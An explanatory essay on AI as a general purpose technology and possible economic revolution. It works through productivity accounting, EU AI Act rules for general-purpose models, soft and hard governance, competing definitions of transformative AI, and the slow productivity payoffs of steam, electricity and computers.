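# AI as a Transformation of Economic Production, and What It Implies for the Scale of Governance

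## General purpose technologies, economic production, and soft and hard governance

A general purpose technology spreads through most of an economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples, and economists have been asking for some years whether artificial intelligence is another. AI could also bring about a rarer kind of change. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that if AI replaced human labour in most kinds of work, the change would be comparable to the rise of farming or industry.

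Both ideas concern production, meaning how a society turns work, equipment and knowledge into goods and services. People use them to argue that because the economic change will be enormous, the rules governing it should be too. The inference is natural but loose, because rules can be "enormous" in several unrelated ways and the economic claims rest on concepts that are easy to misread.

### Output, inputs and what is left over

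Economists write production as a function:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is a year's output. K is capital, including machines, buildings, software and the results of research. L is labour. F is the rule that turns capital and labour into output. A, which roughly stands for know-how, multiplies the result, so if A doubles, the same workers with the same machines make twice as much.

Nobody can observe A directly. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow showed how to infer it, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, still builds its estimates on his method. Statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of the value of output:

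growth of A = growth of Y − (capital's share × growth of K) − (labour's share × growth of L)

The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of American private businesses outside farming grew 2.6% in 2025, on preliminary figures. Capital grew 2.7% and labour 1.1%. The two combined grew 1.7%, which implies weights of about 0.38 for capital and 0.62 for labour. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of growth (0.38 × 2.7) and labour about 0.7 (0.62 × 1.1). The remainder is 0.9 points, or 0.8 in the Bureau's published figure, which is calculated from unrounded data. So a little under a third of the year's growth did not come from added capital or labour.

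Solow called the remainder technical progress, but that 0.8% also includes the effects of better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. AI's contribution is also hard to identify in it, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software and research as capital, so a firm that buys an AI tool adds to K. Total factor productivity rises only if output grows by more than the added capital accounts for. An economy could therefore spend heavily on AI, and gain from it, while A grew at an ordinary pace.

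The method also assumes that markets are competitive, so each input earns what it adds to output, and that doubling both inputs doubles output. Because A sits outside the brackets, the method further assumes that progress lifts the whole function without favouring capital or labour. This last assumption fits automation awkwardly, since machines are often meant to do what workers did before.

Newspapers more often quote labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. It rose 2.2% in 2025, but 0.9 percentage points of that came from workers having more capital to work with and 0.4 from changes in the workforce's mix of age, education and sex.

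### What makes a technology general purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general purpose technology" in 1995. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain the idea using three criteria: pervasive use across many sectors, continued improvement, and complementary innovation, meaning that the technology also makes its users more inventive.

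Electricity meets all three criteria. Factories, railways, offices and homes all came to run on it. Generators, motors and transmission lines kept improving. Electricity also led to complementary innovation, which is the least obvious of the three criteria and probably the most important. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved some money on energy, but they gained more when they rearranged the factory around the new source of power, which electrical engineers could not do for them. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, rank electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important cases so far, and note that electricity spread more broadly.

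Complementary innovation also creates a feedback loop. A better motor gives manufacturers a reason to redesign their machines around it, and the redesigned machines create demand for better motors. Motor makers respond, which makes another round of redesign worthwhile. According to Agrawal and colleagues, this loop between the industry that produces a technology and the industries that use it distinguishes general purpose technologies from other useful technologies. It is why a single invention can raise growth for a long time.

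The loop is also why the gains tend to come late. Economists call the users' share of the inventing "co-invention", and it is expensive. Dranove and co-authors (2014), summarised by Agrawal and colleagues, studied American hospitals that had adopted electronic medical records. Costs fell at hospitals that could draw on a large local pool of health-technology workers, though only after several years. Hospitals without such a pool lacked the people to rebuild the work around the same technology, and after six years they still had substantially higher costs and little benefit.

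Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that AI is a general purpose technology. They point to rapid growth in AI patents and to mentions of AI in job postings and earnings calls across many industries. AI might instead be an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, part of a broader technology of data science, or not a general purpose technology at all. Patents and job postings are decent evidence of wide use and steady improvement, but weaker evidence of co-invention, because much of it takes place inside firms as changes to management and routine.

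### Cheaper production and a different kind of production

Each general purpose technology makes a particular input cheaper. Steam did this for power and the internet for communication. Agrawal and colleagues describe AI as doing it for prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. When prediction gets cheaper, firms use more of it to detect fraud, rank search results, and assist with diagnoses. Production still requires the same inputs as before, including bank staff and doctors, but one of them costs less.

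A few changes in history went further and altered the inputs that production depends on. Once people farmed, a society's output depended on land and on human and animal muscle. Coal-burning engines reduced the dependence on muscle but did little to reduce the dependence on human thought. A modern economy still needs people to design, decide, check and persuade at almost every step. A technology that took over that work as well would change the inputs to production again, not just lower a cost.

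The production function shows why the difference matters. If the 2025 weights never change, doubling all the capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 30%, and doubling it again adds about another 30%. Labour limits the gains because the same number of people have ever more machines to work with. If machines can do everything workers do, doubling the machines amounts to doubling both inputs, and output doubles. The formula is idealised and leaves out land, energy and any task that machines still cannot do, so these results are not a forecast. But they do show that AI that makes work more productive, by however much, does not have the same effect on the economy as AI that does the work.

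Machines that replace workers may also spread at a different speed from machines that assist them. Co-invention slowed the spread of earlier technologies because people had to redesign their own work around them. Replacement might be faster, because some of that redesign might be unnecessary or the machines might do it, but firms might also find replacement harder to organise than assistance. The definition of a general purpose technology is consistent with either outcome.

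### General purpose technology, general-purpose AI and GPT

Economists abbreviate "general purpose technology" to GPT, which is easily confused with the name of OpenAI's GPT models. There, the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of neural network and the way its makers train it. The general purpose technology, if there is one, is AI as a whole, or perhaps computing as a whole, rather than a single product such as GPT-4.

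"General-purpose AI" is a third concept, and a legal category in Europe. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems or applications. The definition applies however the model is released, but it excludes models still in research or development before they reach the market. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product built on such a model that can itself serve various purposes.

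Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission offers a rough test in its *General FAQ* on these rules. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The presumption can be wrong in either direction. For example, a model above the threshold that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

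The AI Act classifies a model as general-purpose based on what it can do, while economists identify a general purpose technology by its effects on the rest of the economy. If every hospital, court and newsroom adopted the transcription model and reorganized their work around it, an economist would see a contribution to a general purpose technology, but the model would remain outside the Act's general-purpose category. Conversely, a very versatile model that hardly anyone used would meet the legal definition but have no measurable effect on production.

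In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) draw a legal distinction between AI built for one task and AI that can serve many. Developers build a task-specific system, such as one that scores credit applications, to predict one outcome from labelled examples. They train a general-purpose model on a broad exercise, such as filling in missing words, and can then use what it learns to draft contracts, write code or tell children's stories. Regulators can say what a good credit score looks like, but it is much less clear what they should test in a model with no set task.

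### Soft governance, hard governance and scale

Governance here means the rules, institutions and practices through which people steer the development and use of AI. Soft governance consists of norms, standards, codes and voluntary commitments that no court or regulator enforces directly. For example, governments that endorse the AI principles issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2019 face no penalty for falling short of them. Hard governance consists of binding, enforceable statutes, regulations and treaties. The leading example for AI is the EU AI Act. The European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start using fines to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators have so far issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations,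 and that the EU stood out by choosing binding rules.

Soft law can put serious pressure on firms. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, count an insurer's conditions for coverage as soft law, and a firm that cannot get insurance has a serious problem. Soft instruments can also come before hard ones. States adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without giving it legal force, and Wallach and colleagues treat it as a case of governments trying out commitments before formalising them. Some hard law demands fairly little. For example, the AI Act's binding duty to publish a summary of the content used to train a model is fairly modest.

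Someone who says that a big technology needs big governance could mean any of four kinds of scale. The rules for general-purpose AI models, as the European Commission describes them, address each one.

| Dimension | The question it asks | The EU's answer for general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What do the rules cover? | Models of significant generality on the EU market |
| Urgency | How soon do they apply? | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026; models already on the market have until August 2027 |
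| Stringency | How much do they demand? | Mainly documentation and a copyright policy; testing, incident reporting and security for the most capable models |
| Level | Who acts: firms, a state, or states together? | States together, through the Commission |

The dimensions can move separately and sometimes conflict. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to come out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A model's many uses have little in common except technical properties such as size and training compute, so regulators who want to cover every use at once end up regulating these, which are poor indicators of the harm in any one use. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses. Their argument is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on the setting, but less so for what the AI Act calls systemic risk, which by definition comes from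 the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread to everything built on them.

For those models, the EU relies on a trigger, a measurable condition at which stronger duties begin. The main trigger is 10^25 floating point operations of training compute. This threshold is crude, and the European Commission does not treat it as decisive. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as subject to the stronger duties, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that they should not apply.

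The need to act early conflicts more directly with the need to govern AI internationally. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance because it imposes duties before the harms are plain. The EU could do that because it already had institutions able to pass and enforce a regulation. No comparable global institutions exist for AI, and negotiating a treaty takes time. Wallach and colleagues conclude that international governance cannot wait for one, so they accept weaker instruments that can start sooner. Of the five components in the framework they favour, only the body with enforcement powers would need a treaty. The other four, including an observatory to track AI's effects, could begin as soft law.

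Anyone who infers the size of the response from the size of an economic change therefore has to say which dimension of the response they mean. The evidence on production consists of growth rates, adoption figures, case histories, models and forecasts. Does any of it settle how much the rules should cover, how soon they should apply, how strict they should be, or who should make them?

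## The argument that AI could be a revolutionary technology

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general purpose technology. He also argues that if AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, it would probably set off a period of unusually profound change, most comparable to the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming. These claims call for different evidence because the first is about the present and the second is conditional.

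### A gradual change and a deep one

In discussing the claim that AI is a general purpose technology, Garfinkel draws on earlier examples such as electricity and the digital computer. He finds that general purpose technologies typically transform economies, armed forces and politics, but very gradually and in a staggered fashion, because frictions and barriers hold them back. Someone who accepts only the general purpose claim should expect AI to change a great deal over a long time, in some places much earlier than in others.

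The replacement claim concerns how deeply AI would change production. It does not specify when the change would begin or imply that it would then be quick. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, about a hundred years, and farming took far longer to spread. The view that AI will be both revolutionary and fast needs a further premise, such as that machines which replace workers require less reorganisation than machines which assist them. That may be true, but the two precedents do not support it.

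Writers often conflate the depth of a change with its speed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) presents the central question about AI's trajectory as whether it will follow a path like that of electricity or computing, where diffusion and regulation gradually take hold, or lead to a "singularity" in which familiar laws and governance tools could quickly become obsolete. But a change could also be as deep as industrialisation and take several generations.

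A deep economic transformation does not guarantee that people can influence its long-run outcome either. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) grants that AI may bring changes comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but doubts that people had much leverage over the long run during either one. Someone in England in 1780 who wanted industrialization to turn out well for people today probably could not have done much about it. Garfinkel was speaking to people choosing which causes to work on and fund, so his doubt does not apply directly to governments, which have more means than an individual.

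### Wide use and the replacement of labour

Garfinkel states the replacement claim as a single conditional. The reasoning behind it can be reconstructed, in words that are not his, as follows:

1. Nearly all production today depends on human labour.
2. AI comes to supplant human labour in most domains.
3. Production then largely stops depending on an input that every earlier society needed.
4. Changes in what production depends on reach far beyond the economy, as they did with farming and with coal-powered industry.
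5. So AI brings a change comparable in depth to those two.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The fourth premise rests on only two cases, and neither closely resembles AI, since farms and factories both needed many workers. These cases are evidence that new inputs can transform a society, but they offer little evidence about a society that no longer needs most people's work.

The argument depends most on its second premise. If that premise said only that people in most domains *use* AI, the third step would not follow, and the argument would describe a technology like electricity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone accept that electricity and the internal combustion engine transformed many parts of life, but they rank both below the two revolutions because neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as farming did, or appears to have shifted measures of human well-being as sharply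 as the Industrial Revolution did.

Evidence of wide use therefore supports the claim that AI is a general purpose technology, but has little bearing on the claim that it will replace human workers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI already meets all three criteria for a general purpose technology, and lists fields from medicine to transportation in which it enables further innovation. All of this could be true even if hospitals employed as many doctors as before. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) comes nearer to the replacement claim by calling AI a "General Purpose Cognitive Technology" with applications as broad as human thought, though a tool that helps with every kind of thinking may still need a person to use it.

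Garfinkel's 2018 talk offers a modest reason to take the second premise seriously, which is that machines able to do everything humans do seem at least physically possible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sketch a route they call speculative. Systems that combine language interfaces with powerful decision-making could improve through research that keeps people involved, until together they could replace most current jobs. This would not require a single machine with a human-like mind, because many separate services could cover the work between them.

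In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in an IMF magazine, Kishtainy (2025) considers the possibility that AI is a general purpose technology on a par with steam and electricity, but draws on history to warn against extreme predictions. He points out that two centuries of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. Technology made workers more productive, which could raise the demand for them.

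This record is a good reason to doubt the second premise, though not the conditional itself. But the technologies in it left people with plenty to do. Dafoe (2022) argues in *AI Governance* that the past two centuries favoured labour, arguably because labour complemented the new technologies, and that this may not continue indefinitely. The record shows that complementarity has lasted a long time, but not whether it would survive a machine that did both the old jobs and the new ones.

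Another difficulty is that Garfinkel's chapter requires AI to replace people only in *most* domains, whereas in his 2018 talk he imagines machines that can do *all* the things humans can do. The third step is secure if machines can do everything, but otherwise it depends on how important the remaining human work is. If AI did nine-tenths of the tasks in an economy, production would still depend on people for the remaining tenth, and some of those tasks could be bottlenecks that limit total output however cheap the others become.

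### Where to draw the line

Other writers use the term "transformative AI" for roughly what Garfinkel has in mind. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as possible future AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers any way AI might cause such a change, so AI that sped up science enormously could qualify even if most people kept their jobs.

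Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that "comparable" is unclear, and that other definitions are no better. An earlier one of Dafoe's, for instance, speaks of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what counts as radical. They start instead from practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then ask how broad the change is and how extreme, which gives three levels:

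- **Narrowly transformative AI** irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They think wider use of existing surveillance tools or autonomous weapons could be enough.
- **Transformative AI** irreversibly changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be a key sign.
- **Radically transformative AI** is also extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically, or to reverse trends that people had thought irreversible.

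The middle level is easy to misread because "transformative AI" has two meanings. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term for what Garfinkel calls a general purpose technology, while Karnofsky's use of it corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI".

All three levels concern AI's *potential* to cause such change, so a technology can qualify before any of that change has happened. This helps people who want to prepare early, but it also makes the labels hard to test, because it is hard to show that a technology lacks that potential.

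Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also raise a problem for their own top level. No clear evidence shows that any single technology has caused a change of that size by itself. Steam power may have started the Industrial Revolution, but clusters of technologies and other social factors seem to have sustained it. They answer that AI may itself be a cluster, because the same underlying methods produce language processing, computer vision and robotic learning. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why steam led to so much more than electricity did, which they regard as an open question.

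They also doubt that the levels must come in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading, at least directly, to broader change. Radically transformative AI could also arrive without milder effects to warn of it. If so, slow adoption today would be weak evidence that a deeper change is far off.

Dafoe offers three ways of looking at AI. As a general purpose technology, AI resembles steam engines and electricity, and Dafoe expects it to grow the economy while disrupting groups that depend on older processes. As an information technology, it resembles writing and the printing press. Developing a model costs far more than running one copy of it, which encourages dominance by a few firms. As an intelligence technology, it resembles other things that have improved the ability to solve cognitive problems, such as the abacus, bureaucracies and markets.

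The intelligence lens highlights the replacement of labour. Mechanical calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but made other mathematical skills more valuable. Dafoe treats which effect will be stronger for AI as an open question, with large consequences for inequality and growth. He gives even more attention to whether people can control systems more intelligent than they are. Loss of control would also bring profound change, and it could happen even if nearly everyone still had a job.

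| Author | What crosses the line | Must AI replace labour? |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | AI supplants human labour in most domains | Yes, on the route he describes |
| Karnofsky | AI brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | No |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Irreversible, broad change that radically shifts measures of human progress or reverses entrenched trends | No, though it is their likeliest route |
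| Dafoe | No fixed threshold; much depends on whether AI substitutes for human thinking and stays under control | No |

Garfinkel's condition is practical because economists can observe whether machines are taking over people's work while it is happening, whereas historians may need decades to decide whether a transition was comparable to industrialisation. However, his condition does not cover other ways a transition could be as deep.

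### AI as a stage of the information technology revolution

"Revolution" can also refer to a smaller change. Drawing on Carlota Perez and others, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list five technological revolutions since 1770, from the large-scale use of coal to the convergence of computers and telecommunications after 1980. The first two together make up the first industrial revolution. By this count, one occurs every few decades, so AI could be part of a technological revolution without being revolutionary in Garfinkel's sense.

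In *Second machine age or fifth technological revolution*, Perez examines technologies as "interrelated constellations". Perez and Murray Leach (2021), in *Technological Revolutions*, associate each revolution with its own raw materials, infrastructures and forms of organisation as well as its general purpose technologies. On this approach, a single impressive invention does not amount to a revolution, and there is good reason to treat AI as a further stage of the information technology revolution, because it runs on that revolution's chips, data centres and networks.

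That would not necessarily make AI slow. In her 2011 essay *The financial crisis and the future of innovation*, Perez describes two or three decades of early growth that end in a financial collapse, then two or three more in which the technology spreads until it matures. She regards the crashes around the turn of the century and in 2008 as the collapse for information technology. By that timetable, AI took off during the period of wide diffusion, when much of the equipment it needs was already in place. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone similarly argue that AI could plausibly match electricity's effects in a much shorter time because it combines with so many existing information technologies. Kishtainy, by contrast, is willing to count AI as a distinct general purpose technology but expects its full economic impact to take time.

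AI's dependence on older infrastructure does not settle whether it is a separate revolution. Computers depend on electricity, and economists still count them separately. Perez and Murray Leach deny that anyone can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, since each divides history to answer a different question. The choice of framework also matters little to the claim that AI could replace human workers. If software took over most human work, the effect on people who had lived by their wages would be the same whether historians counted AI as part of the fifth revolution or as a sixth.

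### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, argue that calling AI a general purpose technology is premature and probably wrong, because AI has many uses but is not widely used. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of American job postings in the information sector, the highest share of any sector, and 0.1% in construction. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning.

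Those figures predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so they cannot show whether AI is pervasive now, and Vannuccini and Prytkova acknowledged that adoption was still changing. Their distinction is still useful because a list of industries where somebody uses AI, such as the one in *AI and the Economy*, shows only that AI has many uses, not that it is pervasive.

Vannuccini and Prytkova's more durable objection is that AI is not a single technology. It combines algorithms, computing power and data, each with its own industry, and different users need different things from them. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and chips that use little power. Drug companies want algorithms they can explain and medical data they are allowed to use. Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore propose that AI is becoming a large technical system, a category that includes railways, telecommunications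 and energy supply. Historians of such systems study the firms and institutions that build them, the lagging components that hold the rest back, and the momentum that makes a mature system hard to redirect.

*An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) agrees with them, partly because people can embed AI in so many other technologies that its pervasiveness is hard to measure. But a technology can be pervasive even when its spread is hard to measure.

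The two categories also overlap. Dafoe lists electricity and rail transport among the general purpose technologies, while Vannuccini and Prytkova give railways and energy supply as examples of large technical systems. Their contrast works best if "general purpose technology" means a stand-alone component such as an electric motor. If it can also mean electrification as a whole, AI could be both. AI's direct role in invention, such as searching for new drugs, does not clearly set it apart from general purpose technologies either. Vannuccini and Prytkova treat this role as a departure from the general purpose model, but Kishtainy says that general purpose technologies often involve a new "method of invention".

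They also add a test of uniqueness, which AI fails because people or older software can usually do the same job. This does not weaken Garfinkel's conditional, since a machine that replaces workers has to be a close substitute for them. But they also found that AI was mostly replacing older software, in activities such as online retail that already relied heavily on capital, and was not substituting capital for labour. In 2021 that was evidence against the second premise. However, the systems they studied were mostly tied to one task, and general-purpose models that can draft contracts and write code have since made the finding a poor guide to what AI could replace.

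Vannuccini and Prytkova also argue that the main delays with AI lie with producers, who must first obtain data, hardware and skilled staff, whereas with earlier general purpose technologies users had to reorganise before they could benefit. This difference affects how quickly AI can spread, because a well-funded producer can buy data or start from an existing model, but a hospital needs more than money to redesign its routines. Both kinds of delay probably exist, and if the producers' delays shrink first, the speed of adoption will depend on how quickly users reorganise.

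Even if firms adopt AI slowly, policymakers might not have much time to influence how it develops. Vannuccini and Prytkova want them to identify the points where AI's development could take different paths, before the system has so much momentum that it is hard to correct. On their account, AI could take decades to change how most firms work, while a few large companies settled much of the system's design in the first few years.

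## How steam, electricity and computers changed production

Much of the case that AI will take decades to change how most firms work rests on three earlier technologies. Steam power in Britain, and electricity and computers in the United States, brought their largest measured gains long after their first commercial use. The delays had different causes, and those causes matter more for AI than the length of the delays.

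### Steam

Thomas Newcomen's engines were already pumping water out of British mines when James Watt patented a much better engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam then added to the growth of output per worker, counting both the increase in steam power per worker and the fall in the cost of supplying it.

For example, he estimated the second effect for 1870 to 1910 from the fall in the yearly cost of one horsepower, which went from £7.9 to £4.0 after inflation. He multiplied the saving of £3.9 by the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period to get about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

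Crafts made similar estimates for railways, which at first ran entirely on steam. The figures below are percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its largest contribution, still modest, came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

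Steam power spread slowly, mainly because the early engines were too inefficient. Watt's low-pressure engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do what a mid-19th-century high-pressure engine did with 5. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, adopted high pressure early in the century, but it did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Water power remained cheap in the meantime, and steam did not match it until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

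Railways spread much faster. The first major line opened in 1830, the main trunk routes were in place by the early 1850s, and railways were contributing to growth well before then. The lag is therefore much shorter when measured from when steam became good enough for a particular use than from Watt's patent.

Crafts's figures leave out indirect gains, such as those from factories clustering in cities once better engines supplied smooth, reliable power. He thinks these gains mostly came after 1850, so including them would raise the estimate of steam's contribution but would not date it any earlier.

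### Electricity

Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened at the start of the 1880s, and electricity probably first ran factory machinery in 1883. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) pointed out that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery around 1900. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Reliable motors had been on sale since 1885, but factories were laid out for steam.

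Devine (1983) reconstructs that layout from engineers' accounts in *From Shafts to Wires*. A single steam engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Belts and pulleys carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

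At first, factory owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and connected it to the old shafts. In 1895, one such motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. This was convenient when the power came from a distant river, but the factory otherwise worked as before.

In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A General Electric plant in Schenectady used 43 motors across perhaps 40 workshops. Firms could switch off an idle department, and typically used 20 to 25% less coal. However, fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving reduced total costs by less than 1%.

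The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order the work was done, install cranes anywhere and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers were early enthusiasts, so their gains were probably larger than average. Still, the gain from the new layout was many times the saving on coal.

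Most factories waited another twenty years. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that it did not pay to scrap a serviceable plant. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper from about 1914, partly because the utilities largely escaped regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s, firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive from the start.

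Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of separate inventions.

Besides electrifying, these industries all faced higher labour costs. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong new reason to use labour well. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and higher wages, so electricity alone does not account for the whole 5%.

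As a latecomer to electrification, Britain could copy a technology that others had already worked out. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as America's. But Britain gained much less from the technology than America did. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright suggest this was because American firms had more experience of managing expensive labour, and American high schools supplied workers who could easily learn new routines.

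### Computers

Businesses began buying computers in the 1950s. In 1987 Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle economists now call the Solow paradox. The puzzle soon got worse, with American labour productivity growing by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996, 2.25 percentage points below its pace in 1950–1972, according to *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

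David sets out the three main explanations economists offered. Official statistics might have missed the gains. Enthusiasts might have oversold computers, which were still a small part of the capital stock. Or the gains might be real but slow to arrive, because firms first needed new skills, equipment and forms of organisation. David preferred the last explanation and argued for it mainly by comparing computers with electricity.

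Crafts's accounting makes the paradox look smaller. He reworked estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel for American businesses outside farming, counting both the use of computers and telecommunications equipment and the rising efficiency of the industries that made that equipment. Between 1974 and 1990, these together contributed 0.68 percentage points of the 1.36% annual growth in labour productivity, or half. Steam never contributed as much. Overall growth was slow because everything else contributed so little, and Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why people expected so much of computers so soon.

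The surge came between 1996 and 2001, when labour productivity grew by 2.43% a year. Computers and telecommunications contributed 1.79 percentage points of that growth. Syverson's slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), report that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, for example, it fell from 2.2% to 1.2% a year.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how a new technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. The retraining and redesign it requires are an investment, much like buying a machine, but statisticians mostly don't count them as one. They record the wages a firm pays and its lower output, but not the asset it is building.

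Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its routines around new software. The next year all 100 are back in production, and the new routines add two units to output.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 102 |
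| Value of new routines, at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Productivity if statisticians counted the routines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 13%. The bottom row stays constant because the firm makes 90 units of goods and 10 of routines during the redesign, and the two extra units it makes afterwards are the return on those routines, like the return on a machine. To isolate the error, the example assumes that the technology has no other benefit. Over time, the error follows a J-shaped curve, dipping below zero and then rising above it.

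Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock prices to estimate the size of the hidden investment. If buying computers raises a firm's market value by more than the computers cost, they infer that the firm has built something else of value alongside them. With this correction, they calculate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, but growth was still weak after the correction. The estimate also depends on how far stock prices reflect useful assets, since speculation and expected monopoly profits raise prices too.

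The J-curve is easy to misuse, because one would expect flat productivity in AI's early years both if firms were making unmeasured investments in it and if it were a disappointment. Weak productivity figures from those years are therefore poor evidence against AI and no evidence for it.

### Armies and wages

Electricity changed military power as well as factories, and appears to have done so just as slowly. Its effects on armed forces were broad and late, and many came indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy. Countries with a strong electrical industry were better able to exploit them. A narrower invention, such as the aircraft carrier, affects one kind of fighting much more directly. If AI resembles electricity in this respect, the first AI weapons will be a poor guide to its eventual military importance, and the strength of a country's civilian AI industry may be a better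 one.

The effect of industrialisation on British workers is more disputed. Kishtainy describes how the spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheap, which raised the demand for weavers and their wages. Power looms later ruined the weavers' trade, and hand-loom weavers worked 18-hour days for collapsing pay. Friedrich Engels observed their poverty in Manchester. The economic historian Robert Allen later found a wider pattern, now known as Engels' pause, in which output per worker rose in the early decades of industrialisation while real wages stagnated. Wages caught up only after the mid-19th century. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these decades as an early example of the costly investment phase in their J-curve.

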